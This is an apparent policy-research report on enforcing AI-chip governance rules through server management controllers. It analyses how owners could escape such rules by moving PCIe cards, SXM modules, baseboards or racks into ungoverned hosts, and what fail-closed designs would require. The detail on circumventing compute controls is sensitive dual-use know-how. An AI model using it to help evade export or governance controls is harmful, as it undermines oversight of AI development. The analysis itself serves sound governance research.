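# Running AI accelerators outside the servers that govern them

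## Why enforcement outside the chip can be left behind

AI accelerators are processors that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most capable models need many thousands of them, so governments and researchers have come to see controlling accelerators as a way to regulate AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the usual reasons. Chips are physical objects, so people can't copy them as they copy data or algorithms. A few companies control their supply. High-end data-center AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips. The United States already restricts their export. Some proposals go further and build rules into the equipment, so that an accelerator has to prove where it is, or stops working when a licence runs out.

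Many of these proposals put the rule in the accelerator itself. Others, aimed at machines already in use, would put it in the surrounding server, usually in the small controller that manages the server. This is off-die enforcement, meaning that hardware outside the accelerator's own silicon (the "die") enforces the rule. Its weakness is that an owner who can run the accelerator in another computer escapes the rule. How much this matters depends on how hard the accelerator is to move, which differs greatly between a plug-in card and a rack that works as a single machine.

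### From chip to rack

Here, an accelerator means the processor chip and its memory. The best known are the data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) made by Nvidia and AMD. Accelerators come on two kinds of circuit board. A PCIe card fits the standard expansion slot that ordinary computers use for gaming graphics cards. A module lies flat on a larger board and normally can't run without one. Nvidia's modules use its proprietary SXM format. AMD, Intel and others use OAM, a published standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs.

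The larger board is the baseboard. Nvidia's HGX baseboard carries eight SXM modules and the NVSwitch chips that join them over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between accelerators. Server makers buy the baseboard as a finished unit and build a server around it.

Cards and baseboards both need a host, a computer with ordinary processors (CPUs), main memory and an operating system, which loads the accelerator's driver software and sends it work. In a server, the CPUs and memory sit on the host motherboard, along with the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is a small separate computer that monitors and controls the machine independently of the operating system, so an administrator can restart the server remotely after its main software has crashed. The "baseboard" in its name is the server's motherboard, not the board under the accelerators. That board often has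 its own management controller, the HMC, which reports to the server BMC.

The chassis is the metal case that holds all this, along with power supplies and cooling. A rack is a cabinet that holds many chassis. In rack-scale systems, the whole rack is one product. In Nvidia's NVL72, for example, 72 GPUs spread across thin trays share one NVLink network.

### The case for putting the rule in the server

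*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists several rules that could be enforced, including a restriction on the approximate location of chips, a limit on the total computation that goes into a model, and a requirement to hold an unexpired licence for computations above a certain size. The proposed design pairs each accelerator with a "guarantee processor", an auxiliary chip that monitors the accelerator's inputs and outputs and can block it from operating.

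Such a processor is best placed on the accelerator chip itself. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that signals that never leave the chip are much harder for attackers to alter. A control made with the same mask as the rest of the chip is also hard to omit from part of a production run. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add the change to all leading accelerator designs. Older accelerators would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation launches. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work in earnest. If one started in December 2026, its governed chips would displace the others between mid-2030 and late 2034.

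The displacement figure is more reliable than the design figure. It rests on data from Epoch AI, a research institute, about how much Nvidia computing power of each generation is installed. The design figure is a rough guess, since Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. Petrie and Aarne add that the total time would grow if the build-up of computing power slowed, because old machines would keep their share of installed computing power for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their agreement at the upper end is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

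Meanwhile, companies are filling data centers with accelerators that have no such control. Petrie and Aarne expected the largest build-outs between 2025 and 2030, and thought that AI development after 2030 might still run on the same hardware. They therefore wanted a scheme ready to deploy at scale by 2027, a date only a retrofit could meet. They think retrofits would be especially useful in countries that cannot buy the newest Nvidia generation, where no future chip design would reach the accelerators already installed.

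They describe several places to put the retrofit:

- A separate device could measure the accelerator from outside. A prototype that takes high-resolution power readings already exists.
- A guarantee processor could occupy a spare PCIe slot in the server and, if the accelerator's settings permit, read the accelerator's memory from there.
- A governed version could replace the network interface controller (NIC), the component through which a server exchanges data with the rest of the cluster.
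- A governed version could replace the management controller. Petrie and Aarne treat "hardware management controller" and "BMC" as two names for one part. On a server with a multi-accelerator baseboard they are two devices on two boards, and it matters a good deal which of them carries the rule.

These positions are not equally strong. Traffic between servers has to pass through the NIC, so a governed NIC can monitor a large training run and interrupt it. But operators can replace the NIC, as Amazon does by fitting its own to its NVL72 systems. A management controller sits off the main data path. It is easier to modify because it already has information about the board, such as power use, and a fault in it is less likely to slow the accelerators down. But Petrie and Aarne concede that an attacker may find its readings easier to fake. The management controller also controls the machine's housekeeping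 functions, but a rule placed there works only to the extent that the accelerator needs those functions.

A firmware update could quickly add enforcement to the accelerator itself, using the small programmable processors it already contains. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an accelerator that needs occasional authorization from its manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. A rule enforced this way stays with the accelerator when it is moved to another server. But this approach needs the chip designer's help, because the processors accept only code that the manufacturer has signed. Outside auditors would also struggle to check what proprietary code on a proprietary chip does. The case for starting with the server is therefore strongest when the chip designer, such as Nvidia, will not write and sign the firmware, or when the parties to an agreement do not trust the designer.

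Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker may find a retrofitted control easier to separate from the accelerator than one built into the chip. They suggest putting the accelerator and control together in a secure enclosure, a physical barrier that records tampering or disables the hardware. They also note that the supply chain needs extra protection between manufacture and retrofit. In a server-based scheme, this gap means that someone might be able to move a governed accelerator into any server that left the factory without the governed controller and has not since been converted.

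### What counts as an escape

A server is governed if its controller takes part in the enforcement scheme. An escape happens when the owner takes an accelerator out of a governed server and runs it in an ungoverned host, which is any computer outside the scheme that can operate the accelerator.

Under the definition, the new host can have a BMC as long as that BMC does not apply the scheme's rule, so the owner does not have to build a machine without one. An ordinary server may well be the most convenient choice, since it supplies the power, cooling and management that the accelerator was designed for. Possible hosts include the same server model from before the scheme began, a server from a maker in a country that never joined, a workstation with a free slot, and a carrier board, which lets a single module run in a computer it was not designed for.

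An owner who wants to escape the control will choose the host with the lowest total cost, counting its price, the cost of adapting it, and the value of any performance the accelerator loses there. That total is the only barrier to removal, and better security inside the governed controller does not raise it. A tamper-resistant BMC with flawless code stops an owner who attacks the BMC, but not one who moves the accelerator to another server. Wider coverage helps only when it makes the cheapest remaining host scarcer or more expensive. Quantity also matters, because an owner with eight accelerators needs one suitable server, while an owner with ten thousand needs more than a thousand servers and a building to put them in.

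In an escape, the accelerator is removed from its original server, where the controller can remain intact and uncompromised but has nothing left to govern. Two related problems fall outside this definition. An owner might reprogram or replace the controller and leave the accelerator in place, which is an attack on the controller and calls for familiar computer security defences. Or a smuggler might carry a complete governed server across a border. The controller then travels with the accelerator and may still work if it can check its location.

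How bad an escape is also depends on the rule's purpose. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who do not mind being seen. Evidence of tampering is enough to deter a covert adversary. But a promise about future use has to hold even if the owner openly decides to break it, which requires the hardware to stop working. Ansari argues that international agreements should aim for evidence, as nuclear inspections do, rather than for hardware nobody can defeat. By that standard, a server-level rule could tolerate some escapes if inspectors reliably noticed an empty socket or a missing card. The same evidence is of little use to an export-control authority when the buyer has already disappeared with the hardware.

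### Four units that can move

Owners can move accelerators in four sizes of package, and each leaves a different set of controllers behind.

| What the owner moves | Controllers left behind | Controllers that travel along |
|---|---|---|
| A PCIe card | Server BMC | None |
| A single SXM or OAM module | Server BMC and the baseboard's HMC | None |
| A whole HGX baseboard | Server BMC | HMC |
| A whole rack | None inside the rack | All controllers in the rack |

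A PCIe card is the easiest unit to move because it plugs into a slot that millions of other computers also have. Removing a single module leaves behind more controllers than removing any other unit, but the module also loses the baseboard that supplied its power and its links to neighbouring modules, so a replacement has to supply both. Moving the whole baseboard keeps the eight modules, their switches and their HMC together, and the new chassis has to provide only what the old one did.

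The location of the rule determines which hardware moves defeat it. A rule in the server BMC fails when somebody moves the card, the module or the baseboard out of the server. A governed NIC in one of the host's own slots stays behind in the same three cases, and the accelerator can then use any other NIC. A rule in the HMC would still work after somebody moves the baseboard, and would fail only when somebody removes individual modules. However, a third party would find it harder to put a rule there, because Nvidia supplies the HGX baseboard as a finished unit and would probably have to take part.

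The rack is an exception because its controllers move with it, so an owner who moves a rack escapes only the rules that the building enforces, for instance through its network or power supply. To escape a rule enforced inside the rack, the owner has to separate accelerators from controllers at a smaller scale. How feasible that is depends on how the manufacturer has divided the trays into boards, including whether the controller sits on a plug-in module.

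### Law and products in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, enforcement in server controllers appears to still be a proposal. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI by readiness, from currently deployable to speculative, and places hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature. The closest thing to a legal mandate is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against AI chip smuggling that is not yet law.

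Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved a version on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost the government $12 million through 2031. A move began in July to fold three export-control measures into the annual defense bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the move as an escalation of the technology rivalry with China. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed and that the text of the defense bill was due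 within days.

Passing the Chip Security Act would still not put a rule in anyone's BMC. The March text, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes, gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products abroad. The mechanism may consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic on-site audits count. Another text of the measure, on the House Rules Committee website, defines the term in nearly the same words. A BMC that answered location checks could qualify, and so could an inspector checking serial numbers against a list. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a product has been illegally diverted, using techniques feasible on the date of enactment. That requirement does not call for a device that switches an accelerator off, and the feasibility clause favours existing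 methods over a governed BMC, which has yet to be built.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a company might know about "periodic" inspections in advance and could move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. This objection is especially strong for accelerators that are easy to remove from their servers, because they are just as easy to put back.

The bill's strictest option is a location signal, or "ping". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes it as coming from the GPU itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in private that of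 course they could do it, though they put nothing in writing.

Nvidia has deployed a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require the tool for companies outside the United States that rent out GPU capacity, known as "neoclouds". Customers use it to show the identity and location of their products in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm. Nvidia will also keep checking customer sites in person after shipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement departs from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia first presented the software as an optional service and stressed at the time that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or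 kill switches.

Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a small program that the customer installs on the host, and does not run in the server BMC. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* shows that the agent is an ordinary operating-system package. The agent collects readings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It also requests attestation from the GPU, which is a statement of the GPU's identity and firmware, signed with a key inside the GPU. An Nvidia server compares the statement with the values expected for genuine, unmodified firmware. Nvidia says the agent is read-only and changes nothing on the host. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, while the older Hopper generation gets only the monitoring.

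The signing key is in the GPU, so a Blackwell accelerator can identify itself from any host that runs the agent. On a host without the agent, it sends nothing but still computes as before. If its owner is an overseas neocloud, the company would then have to account for the missing GPU at the next audit.

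## What the management controller does for an accelerator

Published standards and product manuals suggest that an accelerator needs little from the server BMC beyond power and cooling, which other machines can also supply. If the accelerator needed the BMC's authorization to compute, an owner who moved it out of the server would have to find or imitate a controller that provides that authorization.

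*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues at Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, is the fullest public account of how the two devices work together. It describes a common set of management functions for the Open Compute Project. Servers managed different suppliers' accelerators in very different ways, so cloud companies had to do a lot of work to bring each new design into service. Version 0.5 therefore lists the minimum that every supplier should support. Nvidia code from 2024–2025 in OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project for BMCs, cites a "v1 spec", so a later version exists and may require more.

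### From identity memory to firmware update

The simplest case is a PCIe card, which has a small management controller in addition to its main chip. The server's BMC reaches this controller over a slow two-wire bus in the slot connector, separate from the PCIe lanes that carry data between the card and the host's CPUs. Engineers call the BMC's route "out-of-band" and the host's route "in-band". AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* (2023) describes this arrangement for Alveo accelerator cards.

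The BMC first reads the identity memory, a small chip on the card that stores the manufacturer, product name, part number and serial number. This data helps an operator keep an inventory but does not prove that the card is genuine.

The BMC next discovers the card and gives it an address using MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol), which carries management messages between devices inside a machine. The card should be ready within 60 seconds of power-on. Discovery can happen at any point while the server boots, and it usually finishes before the operating system has loaded. The BMC repeats discovery after a power cycle or its own restart.

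The BMC then checks the card by attestation, using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol that lets a device prove its identity and report which firmware it runs. The BMC can repeat the check at any time.

Once the card has passed, the BMC begins routine management using PLDM (Platform Level Data Model), a standard format for sensor readings, settings and firmware updates. The BMC discovers which sensors and controls the card has, then reads values such as temperature and power about once a second. A supplier can group the sensors of several chips into one "cooling domain" so that the BMC can set fan speeds without knowing the card's design in advance.

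The BMC can also change things on the card. It can set a power cap, which limits how much electricity the card draws. Blocker and colleagues require a cap for the whole card and make per-GPU caps optional. The BMC can also trigger a reset, restore the default settings, read the card's firmware version and install new firmware.

A governed BMC would have to enforce its rule with these controls and the server's power switch. If a licence expired, the BMC could lower the power cap until the accelerator was too slow to be useful, reset the accelerator repeatedly, or turn the server off. The BMC must be present and connected to do any of these. A low power cap might remain after the card is moved to another server if the card stores the setting. But the profile also requires the card to support a command that restores the defaults, and does not require it to check who sends that command.

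On a baseboard with several accelerators, the HMC sits between them and the server BMC. The BMC communicates with the HMC mainly through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers with web-style requests. Attestation, firmware updates and most monitoring use this route, while urgent readings such as temperature take a faster, direct one.

DMTF, an industry standards body, publishes all four protocols so that equipment from different makers will work together. Its *DSP2090 1.0.0*, a guide to adding compute modules to a server's management system, notes that many such modules are for sale on the open market. *OCP Summit 2025 Compute Module Aggregation* (Raineri and Ramachandran, 2025) announced a new effort to standardize how servers manage GPUs through Redfish, and warned of compatibility problems in mixed fleets if servers combine the modules' data badly. Such problems make it harder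 to run an accelerator outside a governed server. Better standards will reduce that difficulty, because the more closely manufacturers follow them, the more ungoverned servers can manage a given accelerator without special software.

### What an accelerator needs from a controller

Management functions fall into three classes: signals the accelerator needs in order to start, services that something in the machine must supply, and functions that benefit only the operator.

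| Function | Class | If no controller provides it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, clock and reset signals | Needed to start | The accelerator stays off | Logic in the slot or on the board |
| Fan control | Service | The accelerator may overheat, then slow down or shut off | Fans at a fixed speed, or host software |
| Emergency thermal shutdown | Service | Possible damage, unless the card protects itself | Protection on the card |
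| Power cap | Mainly for the operator | The accelerator draws up to its normal limit | A large enough power supply, or host software |
| Inventory, logs and attestation | For the operator | The operator has no independent record | Host software |
| Remote reset | For the operator | Somebody has to restart the machine another way | Host software or the power switch |
| Firmware update | For the operator | The accelerator keeps its current firmware | Another server's BMC |

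The owner needs these substitutes only if the new host has no BMC of its own.

An accelerator can start without any of the steps that Blocker and colleagues describe. It starts when it receives the right voltages, a clock and a release from reset. An ordinary slot gives a PCIe card all of these, while a bare module needs a more elaborate sequence from its board. A BMC can start the process by switching the server on remotely, but the signals don't show where they came from, so simple logic that produces them in the right order also works.

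Data-center accelerators usually rely on the server's fans or liquid loop for cooling. They need enough airflow or coolant, and a BMC is only one way to control it. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers, had to cool GPUs that it added to existing machines. Its *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) reports that engineers first ran the fans at full speed and still could not keep a fully loaded GPU below 95°C. Installing one more fan brought the temperature down to about 65°C. Once the extra fan had solved the cooling problem, they tuned the BMC to vary the fan speed with the temperature, which saved electricity and reduced wear.

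The blogger vineethac (2026) had a similar result on servers with Nvidia H100 GPUs that overheated in a stress test. After the fan setting was changed from "Optimal Speed" to "Full Speed", every GPU on several machines stayed within safe temperatures and passed the test. The data center's engineers still recommended "Optimal Speed" for regular operation. Constant full speed is therefore a poor choice for a well-run data center, but an owner who wants to escape a rule may accept it.

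Host software can also take over the monitoring. According to AMD's *Management Control* (2023), the host can read the Alveo U45N card's sensors over PCIe, while the server BMC reads them by a separate route. AMD writes in its introduction to out-of-band management that the controller on other Alveo cards also passes all its sensor readings to the host. A program on the host could use these readings to control the fans.

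If cooling fails altogether, some accelerators shut themselves down:

- On the Alveo U55C, according to AMD's *Card Thermal and Electrical Protections* (2023), built-in logic cuts power to the main chip when it reaches 107°C. The card also has limits for electric current and for the temperature of its power supply circuit. Nobody can turn this protection off, and the server needs a cold restart afterwards.
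- The controller on AMD's MA35D card cuts power to both of its processors without waiting for the server, as AMD's *Appendix A* explains.
- Graphcore's C600 card acts in stages. Graphcore's *Thermal protection* gives the temperatures: the card's firmware caps power at 78°C, slows the clock at 85°C and removes power at 92°C.

Poor cooling slows such a card or forces a restart, but probably does not destroy it. The manuals show that self-protection is a familiar design, but not that every product has it, since none of the three cards is a leading GPU for training AI models.

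The remaining functions mostly help people who run many machines and want to know which card is in which slot, restart machines remotely and keep each rack within its power budget. The accelerator computes just as well without these functions. Attestation belongs in this group too, because it protects the operator and a program on the host can also request it, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent does. Firmware updates matter more over time, since an accelerator that never receives them misses security fixes. But the update method is part of the standard, so an ungoverned server's BMC can install the manufacturer's updates too.

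### Who authenticates whom

In SPDM, a "requester" sends requests and a "responder" answers them. In the profile by Blocker and colleagues, the management controller is the requester and the accelerator is the responder.

The controller and the accelerator first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms. The controller then fetches the accelerator's certificate, which links the accelerator's public key to its manufacturer, and sends a challenge that includes a new random number. The accelerator signs its response with its private key. If the key has stayed secret, a valid signature shows that the response came from the device named in the certificate, and the random number rules out a recording of an earlier response. Finally, the controller requests cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware, called measurements, which it can compare with the values it expects.

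The profile requires the accelerator to supply certificates, answer challenges, sign its measurements and take new measurements each time. It does not require mutual authentication, in which the accelerator would also check the controller, although SPDM offers it. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, a summary of the international edition of the standard, includes two-way verification among the main topics.

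It makes sense for cloud companies that the accelerator doesn't authenticate the BMC, because they own and trust the BMC and want to detect counterfeit accelerators or altered firmware. A regulator who wants to keep accelerators in governed servers is instead concerned with genuine accelerators in the wrong machine. Under this profile, the accelerator proves its identity to any controller that requests it, without verifying the controller's identity.

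### Why a missing controller does little harm

An accelerator that follows only the published profile is fail-open, meaning it keeps working when a safeguard is missing. The controller decides when to attest the accelerator, and the profile sets no deadline after which an unchallenged accelerator has to stop. A failed check also changes nothing inside the accelerator, so any penalty, such as turning off the server, has to come from the controller.

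Operators have good reason to want this behaviour, since BMCs restart after faults and updates, and a restart should not interrupt a training run that has been going for weeks. Nvidia's *Known Issues* for its DGX servers reports that when an administrator restarts the BMC, the HMC may restart too, and a USB port occasionally becomes unreachable. The only effect on the baseboard that Nvidia mentions is a short delay in its readings. Because this outage is brief, the example does not rule out a timer that would stop an accelerator after several days.

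Some Nvidia GPUs do not accept work until software enables them, but in the cases that Nvidia documents, that software runs on the host. One case is confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. According to Nvidia's instructions, a GPU in this mode cannot run workloads until the user or a management program marks it "Ready". This takes a separate command on the host, even after the GPU passes attestation.

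The other case is systems in which NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs. These systems use a host program called Fabric Manager, which sets up the NVLink network and works with the driver to initialize the GPUs (Nvidia 2019, a guide since updated for newer generations). If the program is not running, multi-GPU workloads fail to start, according to DigitalOcean's help page *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?*

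An ungoverned host can run the same programs, so neither requirement ties a GPU to a governed BMC. But the "Ready" setting shows that Nvidia has already built GPUs that need permission before they run work. Whoever controls the host can give that permission, so a governance scheme would have to prevent the owner from giving it.

A particular product may depend on its controller more than the standards require. Blocker and colleagues set out minimum requirements, and a manufacturer can add, for example, firmware that slows the accelerator when it receives no management messages. Anyone who designs a server-level rule should therefore test each accelerator model it will cover with a long run under full load, with good cooling and no connection to a BMC. If the accelerator keeps its normal speed throughout, the rule cannot rely on that model needing a BMC, at least for runs of that length.

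### What fail-closed operation would require

For an accelerator to stop when its approved controller is missing, it would need several features that the profile does not require:

- a stored key for recognizing approved controllers, which survives a loss of power and which the owner cannot replace;
- a demand for fresh proof from the controller, both at start-up and at intervals afterwards;
- a gate inside the accelerator that blocks or slows computation when the proof does not arrive.

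The gate would put part of the enforcement in the accelerator itself, so a regulator would again need the chip designer's help.

A recent standard covers the first half of this problem, how a device can check who is sending it commands. DMTF's *All Published Versions of DSP0289* gives 8 December 2025 as the publication date of version 1.0.0. A draft from that October, DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Authorization Specification* (2025), sets out the procedure. The device stores the public keys of parties that may send it certain commands, along with a policy for each key. When a party requests a protected function, the device sends it a challenge. The party signs the challenge together with its command, and the device verifies the signature and checks the policy before executing the command. Here the device checks the controller, which is the reverse of the check in the accelerator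 profile.

The standard was not written to govern computation and would need additions to do so. A DMTF presentation (2025) gives changing a device's certificate and activating new firmware as examples of what a key can authorize. An accelerator could protect both functions and still accept ordinary work from any host. The draft defines a protected resource broadly enough to include the processor itself, but it leaves the choice of policy to others. A chip designer would have to decide to require authorization for computation and then build the mechanism to enforce it.

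The draft's default state is another obstacle. In that state, nobody has taken ownership of the device, and the device does not enforce authorization for keys that are not locked. The future owner is free to take control. DMTF's examples of owners include data-center administrators and cloud providers, the people a governance rule is meant to restrain.

Companies in the supply chain can, however, install a key and lock it before the sale so that the owner cannot change it. A manufacturer could use this to give a regulator lasting authority over new accelerators. It does not help with accelerators that customers already have, which are the main reason for putting a rule in the server. The draft also provides no way to recover a locked key, so if the regulator lost the private half, nobody could replace the key using the standard's own methods.

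The Open Compute Project has a related method for locking an owner's key into a device across power cycles. Changing the key then requires approval from the holder of a second key. The device uses the locked key to verify firmware signatures, so the method can control which code an accelerator runs, but it does not check which server the accelerator is in.

A fail-closed design also needs to let the accelerator run for a limited time without its controller, because even an approved controller will sometimes be out of service. If the accelerator stopped as soon as it lost contact, every BMC restart could interrupt work across a large training run. A longer limit gives operators more time for repairs, but it also gives an owner more time to use the accelerator elsewhere. If the limit were 24 hours, an owner would have to return each accelerator to a governed server every day, which might be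 possible for a single card but hardly for a cluster of thousands.

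## PCIe cards in ordinary computers

PCIe cards are the easiest accelerators to run outside a governed server, because the industry designed the format so that any maker's card would work in any maker's computer. To move a card, the owner switches off the server, takes the card out and puts it into another machine. That machine needs enough power and cooling, but no special electronics.

### What the slot provides

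PCI-SIG, an industry consortium, publishes the rules for the PCIe slot, including the size of a card, its connector, and the order in which power and signals arrive. Blocker and colleagues define a "discrete" accelerator as a GPU on a standard PCIe card. When the computer starts, the motherboard powers up the card in the specified order. The card and slot then run at the fastest speed both support, so a new card can work in an older, slower slot. The motherboard's firmware finds the card, and the operating system loads its driver. The motherboard follows the same steps for a network adapter or a gaming graphics card.

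A large GPU runs at around one volt and draws hundreds of amperes. Voltage regulators on the card produce this current from the 12 volts that ordinary computer power supplies deliver, so the host needs no power circuits specific to that GPU.

Server makers test which cards work in which machines, but their lists are a guide for customers and do not lock a card to a server. Supermicro, a large server maker, lists Nvidia's A100 card for at least seven of its models, which have either AMD or Intel processors and hold between one and eight of the cards. A few combinations of older cards and servers passed Supermicro's own tests, although the notes record no result from Nvidia's qualification test.

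### What a data-center card needs from the chassis

Cooling limits the choice of host computer the most. Gaming cards have their own fans, but most data-center cards have only a finned metal heatsink and rely on the chassis fans to push air through it. According to Nvidia's product brief (2023), the H100 card, which draws up to 350 watts, needs this airflow to stay within its thermal limits. The newer H200 NVL is also two slots wide but draws up to 600 watts. It plugs into a standard slot, but Puget Systems, a workstation builder, warns on its retail page *NVIDIA H200 NVL 141GB PCI-E 5.0 Passive 600W* that the card works only in systems built to fit and cool such powerful GPUs.

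An owner can buy such a system from many makers, or improve the airflow in a weaker one. The changes can be small. According to Supermicro's notes, one server needs an air shroud (a plastic duct) and two extra fans to run Nvidia's small A2 card in a room at 35°C. Another can run three V100 cards if the room stays at or below 25°C, and a third needs three empty drive bays to take AMD's MI210. These older cards draw less power than a 600-watt card, which would need more than a duct and two fans in most of these machines.

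The owner can also run the card below full power. Nvidia describes the H200 NVL's 600-watt limit as configurable, and the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition can run at anything from 400 to 600 watts. A lower limit reduces heat but makes the card somewhat slower.

A PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts, so the rest of a card's power has to come through a cable from the computer's power supply. According to the blog post *96GB and 600 Watts* (2026), the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition takes its power through a single 16-pin connector, and one HPE server holds eight of these cards. At 600 watts each, eight cards at full load draw 4.8 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server, which is too much for an office power socket. One card needs only a large workstation power supply.

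At start-up, the motherboard's firmware also has to assign each device a range of addresses through which the CPU can reach it, and a data-center card may need a range large enough for all of its memory. Some older desktop firmware cannot assign a range that large, and the card then fails to start properly. Server motherboards and most recent workstation motherboards can. This requirement rules out some cheap second-hand hosts but adds little to the cost of a suitable one.

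The chassis that cools the card can be separate from the host. In December 2026, AMD and Liqid, a company that makes equipment for sharing GPUs between servers, announced a system that puts AMD cards in expansion chassis and connects them to a Supermicro server. EconoTimes' *AMD, Liqid Announce Shared MI350P System for On-Premises AI Research* (2026) reports benchmark results for a configuration with 20 GPUs. The owner could leave the cards in place, with their power and cooling, and connect the chassis to a different server. A rule in the first server's BMC would then no longer apply to any of the 20 cards.

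### Current cards and the links between them

Cards have become more powerful, and makers still release new ones. The table gives Nvidia's figures for its cards, taken from the H200 page and the RTX PRO 6000 series page. The figures for AMD's card, which went on sale in May 2026, come from AIMultiple's *AI Chip Makers*.

| Card | Memory | Maximum power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 NVL | 141 GB | 600 W | Chassis fans |
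| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 96 GB | 600 W | Chassis fans |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | 96 GB | 600 W | Own fans |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q Workstation Edition | 96 GB | 300 W | Own fan |
| AMD Instinct MI350P | 144 GB | 600 W | Chassis fans |

Intel plans a card called Crescent Island with up to 480 GB of a slower type of memory, according to Killian's *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* (2026). ServerNews reports in *32 ядра Xe3P и до 480 Гбайт памяти LPDDR5X* (2026) that Intel intends the card for both servers and workstations.

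A buyer can avoid a server-level rule by ordering one of the two workstation editions and putting it in a workstation from the start, so that the card is never in a governed server. These editions have the same amount of memory as the fanless server edition and use the same kind of slot. Puget Systems' *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition 96GB PCI-E* recommends them for machines that cannot cool that one.

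The H200 NVL card is nearly as capable as the SXM module. According to Nvidia, it has the same memory capacity and speed, and about 84% of the module's peak computing rate in the 16-bit format common in AI training. They differ more in how many GPUs can work closely together. An HGX baseboard joins eight modules, while NVLink bridges, small connectors that fit across neighbouring cards, join H200 NVL cards in groups of two or four.

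Each bridged card can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the rest of its group, about seven times the 128 gigabytes per second of its PCIe slot. In a developer blog post, Nvidia puts the total bandwidth for a group of four at 1.8 terabytes per second, with 564 GB of combined memory. A server with eight H200 NVL cards can hold two groups of four, but data passing between the groups takes a slower route. The previous model, the H100 NVL, could only form pairs, with 188 GB of combined memory per pair.

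The bridges attach to the cards rather than the server, so an owner can move all four cards with their bridges and keep the full NVLink speed, as long as the new host has four suitable slots side by side. This is an advantage over a single SXM module, which loses its NVLink connections when it is removed from its server.

The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition has no NVLink, according to *96GB and 600 Watts*. In Nvidia's own server design for this card, network adapters and a PCIe switch carry up to 800 gigabytes per second among eight cards. That equipment belongs to the server, so a job that spreads one model over several cards may run more slowly if the cards are moved to a plainer machine. A job that fits on one card would lose almost nothing. But the card itself is less capable than the H200 NVL, with about a third of the memory speed (about 1.6 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's *RTX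 PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*). Memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text.

The number of possible hosts is also growing. Nvidia (2025) announced that Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro would offer the RTX PRO 6000 in 2U servers, which are about nine centimetres high. Nvidia calls these the most widely adopted rack-mounted systems. Another line, with Nvidia's own CPUs, is due in the first half of 2027. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*, explains that these machines suit companies short of space, cooling and electricity because they use air cooling and standard cases. Those features also make them convenient hosts for a card obtained elsewhere.

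### How much computing power is on cards

No reliable source gives the share of AI computing capacity that is on PCIe cards. The available figures suggest that it is small, perhaps a tenth of what Nvidia now sells.

The closest figure to a count comes from the market research firm TrendForce, whose *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) forecasts that mid-range and low-end products, such as the RTX PRO 4500 and 6000, will make up more than 32% of Nvidia's shipments in 2026. This is a share of units, and each of these cards has much less computing power than a top accelerator. If all of the 32% were cards, and each had, for illustration, a quarter of the computing power of a high-end GPU, cards would make up about 11% of the computing capacity shipped. The true share could be higher, because TrendForce's high-end category probably includes some cards, such as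 the H200 NVL.

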